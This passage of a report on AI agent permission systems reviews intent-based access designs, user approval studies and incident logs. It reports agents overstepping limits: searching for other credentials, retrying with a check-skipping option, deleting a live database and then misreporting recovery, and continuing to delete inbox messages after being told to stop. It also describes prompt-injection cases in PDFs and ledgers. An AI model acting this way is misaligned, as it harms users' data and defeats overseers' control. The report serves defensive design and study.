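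A report of a command's effects doesn't establish that the user authorised them. If the command deleted a folder, the model must still decide whether the user wanted the folder gone. This was easy in the test with hidden tools because nobody had asked for the damage. A trial run also can't undo effects outside the isolated workspace. In the cloud bill example, the machines and the other team's job are outside it, so a copy of the agent's files would reveal nothing about them. The check would have to look up the job in the company's records or ask the other team.

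### Claims that can only tighten a permission

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, July 2026) proposes a check that uses the agent's statements without having to believe them. A statement can make the decision stricter but never more lenient. The agent fills in a form stating the kind of request it is serving, the tool it wants to use, the resources affected, the size of the change, the risk and its own uncertainty. A program compares these claims with facts that the company's server holds independently, such as the user's request, the current policies and the exact contents of the proposed action.

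The comparison ends in one of three results: allow, review by a person, or deny. The ordinary permission rules and any other controls on effects give their own results, and the strictest one applies. With the results ordered allow < review < deny, this is:

decision = max(permission rules, check of claims, other controls on effects)

A persuasive claim can at best lower the middle term to "allow"; it doesn't change the other two. If a claim contradicts a known fact, the result is "deny". If the agent understates the risk or reports high uncertainty, a person reviews the action. A report of low uncertainty has no effect, because the server can't confirm it.

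A claimed quantity must be at least as large as the action's and no larger than the user's request allows. Suppose a user authorises an agent to stop up to 10 machines, and its command would stop 6. A claim of 8 passes. A claim of 4 fails because it understates the action, and a claim of 12 fails because it exceeds the request.

The evidence for the scheme is thin so far. On 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the program gave the specified result every time and admitted none of the 96 with serious contradictions. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules would catch much real over-reach. Agreement was lower, at 156 of 224 attempts, in an exploratory run where commercial models generated the claims.

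The scheme would treat the agent in case C exactly like the agent in case A. Zhu and Wang treat a free-text summary of purpose as advisory, so the agent's innocent explanation cannot authorise anything. In case B, a claim that the action is meant to stop another team's job would probably contradict the limits of the user's request, and the program would deny the action.

So the agent in case B is worse off for being honest, and the agent in case C loses nothing by lying about its purpose. The program can catch lies about tools, machines and amounts, but not about aims. As with any check that penalises admissions, later training could teach the agent to leave out its aims. That wouldn't weaken this check, which never relied on the stated aim, but anyone monitoring the agent's reasoning would find less evidence of what it intended.

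## Permission systems and rules for agents now in use

In spring 2026, most commercial agents worked within limits that people had set by hand. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 commercial agents that April in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Sixteen let users restrict where the agent could work, for instance to one folder. Fifteen asked users to approve individual actions, and 14 followed written rules. They found none that checked actions against an intention that software had inferred from the user's request, although researchers had published several designs for doing so.

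That last figure is doubtful, because in March Anthropic had announced auto mode, which compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for. Michael and Roesner also found an agent inferring intent when they tried five commercial agents in May and June. They had set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it, so they couldn't turn the inference off. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked them every time, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

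### The case for intent-based access control

Some security practitioners want permissions to depend explicitly on intent, which they call intent-based access control. Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* gives the usual argument. If an agent tries to delete data, a rule about actions can't distinguish routine cleanup from misuse, because it covers what the agent does and not why. An agent may also need a customer's personal details to resolve a support ticket but should not use them to train a model. Administrators who can only permit or forbid whole types of action often permit too much to avoid interrupting work. The article proposes keeping the rules about actions and adding checks on the agent's purpose.

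The complaint about coarse rules is fair, but the two deletions will usually differ in ways that a check can look up, such as which files they remove, who owns them and whether anyone asked for the deletion. If they didn't differ in such ways, the aim would matter mainly as a clue to what the agent might do next. The training example resembles purpose limitation under the GDPR, which a company could enforce by giving the support agent access to customer records but not giving it to the training system.

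Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, describes an incident at a large American retailer. An agent had permission to read transaction records and to write to a staging ledger (a working copy of the accounts). It combined these permissions in a way that nobody had anticipated. The resulting accounting problem drew the attention of regulators, although nobody had stolen a password or broken a rule.

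Banerjee proposes checking what task the agent has declared, whether its actions so far look normal for that task, and whether the task needs the permission the agent is requesting. The declaration would carry a cryptographic signature, which can prove which agent made it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. The agent in case C of the cloud bill example could sign "reduce the bill" as easily as the agent in case A.

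The retailer's agent would presumably have declared its task accurately, so checking that declaration wouldn't have helped. Comparing the agent's behaviour with the usual pattern might have helped, but Banerjee doesn't describe the incident in enough detail to tell.

### Whose intent counts

Permission designs often use the word "intent" for different parties' intentions. Banerjee means the agent's intent. The Help Net Security article refers to the purpose behind an action without specifying whose.

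*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) treats three intentions as trusted: those of the organisation that runs the agent, the role it gives the agent, and the developer. Each request is checked against these three, and the user's intention is not trusted. This makes sense for an agent that serves the public. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, whose many users want different things, some of them malicious. If each customer's wishes determined what the agent could do, a fraudster could use it to access someone else's account.

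In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts a session declares its intent in advance, and the system never infers intent from the agent's behaviour. The declaration states an objective and lists the resources and types of action the session may involve, and any it must not. The listed resources must be ones the session could already use, so a declaration can reduce access but never expand it. An operator can choose whether the system blocks an action that doesn't match the declaration or only marks it in the log. For the cloud bill, the user could list their own team's machines, and the program would check each shutdown against that list without needing to interpret the objective.

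### Requests that can only narrow existing rights

Most users won't write such a list for every task. Zhu and Wang therefore have a server derive the limits from the user's message. Their design, which first appeared in June 2026 as Intent-Governed Access Control, works as follows:

1. The server takes the user's own message and ignores attachments, web pages and tool results.
2. A program or a model turns the message into a short-lived certificate, which lists the permitted kinds of action, the records they may affect and the largest permitted effect.
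3. The server hides every tool that the certificate doesn't call for.
4. When the agent proposes an action, the server compares its details and predicted effect with the certificate.
5. Actions that fail are refused, or the server asks the user what they meant. Risky actions that pass still need a further review.

If a user asks the agent to create an entry for yesterday with an amount of 23.50, an entry with an amount of 2,350 or a different date would fail. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the server first issues a certificate for reading. It issues one for deletion only after the user has picked a record.

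For a request *u* made through an application *a*, the governing rule is:

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a)

The left side is what the agent may do during this request, the right side is what the application may ever do, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". This relation holds even if the model completely misreads the request, because the server also applies the standing rules. A second guarantee, that the agent stays within what the user asked for, holds only if the certificate is accurate and the server predicts effects correctly.

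The tests show that the server's protection depends heavily on the certificate. In 176 invented tasks, with certificates designed to match the requests, the server stopped every excess action. In 306 trials with real models, no unsafe action ran, but the server accepted, at rates of 9% to 27%, drafts of actions that the request didn't justify. A correction step removed those drafts but also substantially reduced the amount of useful work done. A request to "cut the cloud bill" would be a hard case because it doesn't specify any machines. The certificate would have to be broad, or the server would have to prompt the user for details.

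In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) apply the idea to each detail of an action. Their system, IntentCap, published in September, permits only one source for each detail. The user supplies the goal, the targets and any approvals, and written procedures supply the steps. The tool's specification determines which calls are possible, and files and tool results supply only data.

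For example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a code repository that the user names. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to report to an attacker's repository instead. An ordinary rule might allow this, because the agent may file reports and the address looks legitimate. IntentCap refuses because the repository's name must come from the user's own words, and this one came from the PDF. The refusal doesn't depend on anyone's aims, so IntentCap would also refuse if the agent had simply mistaken a table heading for the repository's name.

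Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, and IntentCap wrongly accepted none. When they treated all four sources as equally trustworthy, the system accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They haven't yet tested it against attackers who adapt to it, or measured how much it slows an agent down.

IntentCap doesn't let a tool's result determine an action's target unless the user has authorised that way of choosing, so it would have stopped the agent that was told "cancel my job" and looked up the job with the most similar name. This is inconvenient for users who don't remember what their jobs are called, but it would have protected the other job's owner. It fits a principle that Zhou and Zhang draw from their survey of access control, that contextual information can inform a decision without granting authority.

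### The Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, a network and security company, published a design in August 2026 that avoids inferring intent. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock argues that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, and that it would be better to give the agent less power so that there is less to judge.

An organisation writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system limits the agent to the permissions in the template that the user, the agent service and the data's owners all allow. The agent can't negotiate for more. If it needs more, someone has to authorise a new task.

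The limit can also shrink while the agent works, through a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. The organisation specifies beforehand which events, such as reading confidential records, trigger it and which permissions the agent then loses. The system withholds the records until all its parts have removed those permissions, and the task never regains them.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment company's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also open support cases with the payment company, but only until it fetches the report. After fetching it, the agent reads a ledger entry in which somebody has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow the instruction, and the system blocks it. The agent can't put the history in its summary either, because the summary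 can contain only totals and a status.

In this design, the ratchet responds to a foreseeable effect. An agent that holds confidential data and can send it out might leak it, whatever the agent is trying to do, so the system removes its ability to send data out. As a result, an agent with an honest reason to open a support case that night can't do so. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless work and proposes using such refusals as evidence when people revise the template. He warns that repeated refusals alone prove little, since an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine.

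Silverlock objects to relying on inferred intent because "an attacker can shape that signal through the same text" that influences the agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe such an attack as untrusted text borrowing the user's authority. The objection is strong against any check that infers a purpose from everything the agent has read, but much weaker against Zhu and Wang's server, which reads only the user's message, or IntentCap, which prevents a document's text from determining a target. A gap remains when users themselves hand over control, either by telling an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, as Wang and colleagues mention, or by pasting an attacker's text into a message.

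| Design | Whose intent counts | Who writes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee | The agent's | The agent |
| *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* | The organisation's, the role's and the developer's | The organisation and the developer |
| *Bounded Agents* | That of whoever starts the session | The same person or system, in advance |
| Zhu and Wang | The user's | A program or model, from the user's message |
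| Zheng and colleagues | The user's, for goals, targets and approvals | The user, with a model drafting the permission and a program checking it |
| Silverlock | The organisation's, within the user's own rights | Whoever writes the task template |

Only Banerjee's design depends on the agent's own account of its aim. The others mostly use "intent" to mean what this report calls authorisation, so they offer little support for judging an agent by what it is trying to do. Silverlock acknowledges a gap in his model. When an agent serves a team whose members have different rights, nobody has a complete way to stop it from telling one member what only another may see.

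### What people do when an agent asks

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in March. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 1 in 100 were dangerous. Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence of carelessness, because they approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw. About half of users have also written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

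The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent means to do and how, which people may find easier to judge than a line of code. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. That difference could easily be due to chance. Careful code review doesn't make up for approving actions without looking closely, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

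Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Among respondents who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many prompts they approve. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes approved some of the riskiest actions less casually.

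The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. People who admit to skipping reviews are still fairly believable, since the admission doesn't flatter them.

Respondents most often interrupted an agent because it had misunderstood the task (65%), taken a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Their main concern was therefore whether the agent was doing what they wanted. But when Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were firm limits on the agent, visibility into its actions or a way to undo them.

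*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that people also consider a request's apparent purpose when deciding whether to approve it. Of the 107 practitioners who answered its questions about permissions, 67% were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. They don't seem to treat a good fit as proof of safety, however, since 56% would never grant full administrative access and 62% would never grant access to sensitive data. In the wider sample of 115, 63% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed.

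Letting people write their own rules about effects has had disappointing results so far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that a model referred to them, which included all seven. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

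The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the over-reaching actions, compared with 60% for those who were asked to approve every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so the rules rarely allowed or blocked an action outright. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. All 31 who were asked let it phone the airport, and 17 of 23 let it read their private messages. A person had approved 133 of the 148 over-reaching actions that went ahead at the time they came up.

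The experiment shows that people will approve an action they never requested if it looks helpful, and a rule that requires the agent to ask first can't protect them from that. It doesn't establish that writing rules makes people more permissive, because late recruits all went into the rule-writing group, and the difference between that group and the group that had a model's help wasn't reliable after a statistical correction.

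### Incidents and flagged sessions

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other passwords and access keys. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing some software, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Other agents uploaded an engineer's access key to a shared computing cluster and tried to alter the structure of a live database.

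Anthropic attributes the logged cases to overeagerness, and in each of them the agent could have stated its purpose truthfully. The same is true of an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing records. It chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account, and auto mode stopped it before it granted that access. The agent's aim matched the request, but the access far exceeded it. Anthropic chose to publish these examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

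The best-known case outside the AI laboratories is from July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an application. Lemkin had told it to make no changes without his approval. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't recover the data. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live data during development work. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. That protection doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do or on anyone believing its explanation.

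Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use, using sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had already been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The grading combined effects with authorisation but didn't consider the agent's aim.

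These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so they don't show the rates of harm in ordinary use. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of 100,000 manual sessions and 3% of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 of the 1,000 flagged manual sessions and 72 of the 3,000 flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Auto mode would have a lower percentage of seriously harmful sessions among those flagged, but slightly more of them in total.

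Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. People who handle live systems might prefer to approve actions themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode lets an agent run for longer, which gives it more chances to do damage in each session. The comparison also misses any harm that the safety systems didn't flag, and it depends on a model's judgement of what users had asked for. The comparison is weak evidence that auto mode is safer, though it is consistent with the controlled study of testers.

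Judging what a user asked for is difficult even afterwards. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a grading guide that allows an agent more latitude after a vague request, such as "fix the build", than after a precise one. Auto mode allows less after a vague request, and would block a mass deletion after "clean up old branches". Both can be reasonable because they apply at different times. The guide is used after the event, when it is fair to excuse an agent that chose the most natural reading. A permission check runs before anything is lost, when the user can still be asked what they meant. Under the guide, an agent also gets credit for telling the user about extra changes and how to undo them, but only if the changes can be undone.

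### Rules that developers write for their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, treats controlling side effects as a way to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI uses "side effect" more loosely than philosophers do, and includes things an agent does on purpose, such as sending an email or deleting a file. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents have to fill in details that their instructions leave out, and should carefully control their effects on the world while they do so. This guidance applies fully to an agent with excellent intentions, because it can still make errors and still has to fill in details.

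Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) puts more weight on what the model knows. Its few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints, include a ban on giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. They apply when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it would be doing something forbidden, whether or not it wants the harm to occur. In the Model Penal Code's terms, this covers knowledge and some recklessness as well as purpose. "Quite likely" is also a lower threshold than the virtual certainty that English murder law requires. But the threshold depends on what Claude believes, so the prohibitions cover effects it foresees and may miss some foreseeable effects that it doesn't.

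Under the constitution, Claude should weigh less extreme harms by factors such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and whether the people affected have consented. The constitution also sets a higher standard for what Claude does without instructions. A user's stated aim can count against a request. For example, Claude should explain how to carve a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it.

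In case A of the cloud bill, the two companies' rules would probably lead to the same behaviour. An agent following either would find out who owned the machines before shutting them down, because the loss would fall on someone else and might be permanent. In case B, the agent already aims to stop the other team's job, so written instructions to be careful will help only if training has made it care about them.

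Users' written instructions have the same weakness. Many coding agents read a file of project rules at the start of a session, and Wang and colleagues compare relying on such a file to asking the agent to promise to behave. One safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.
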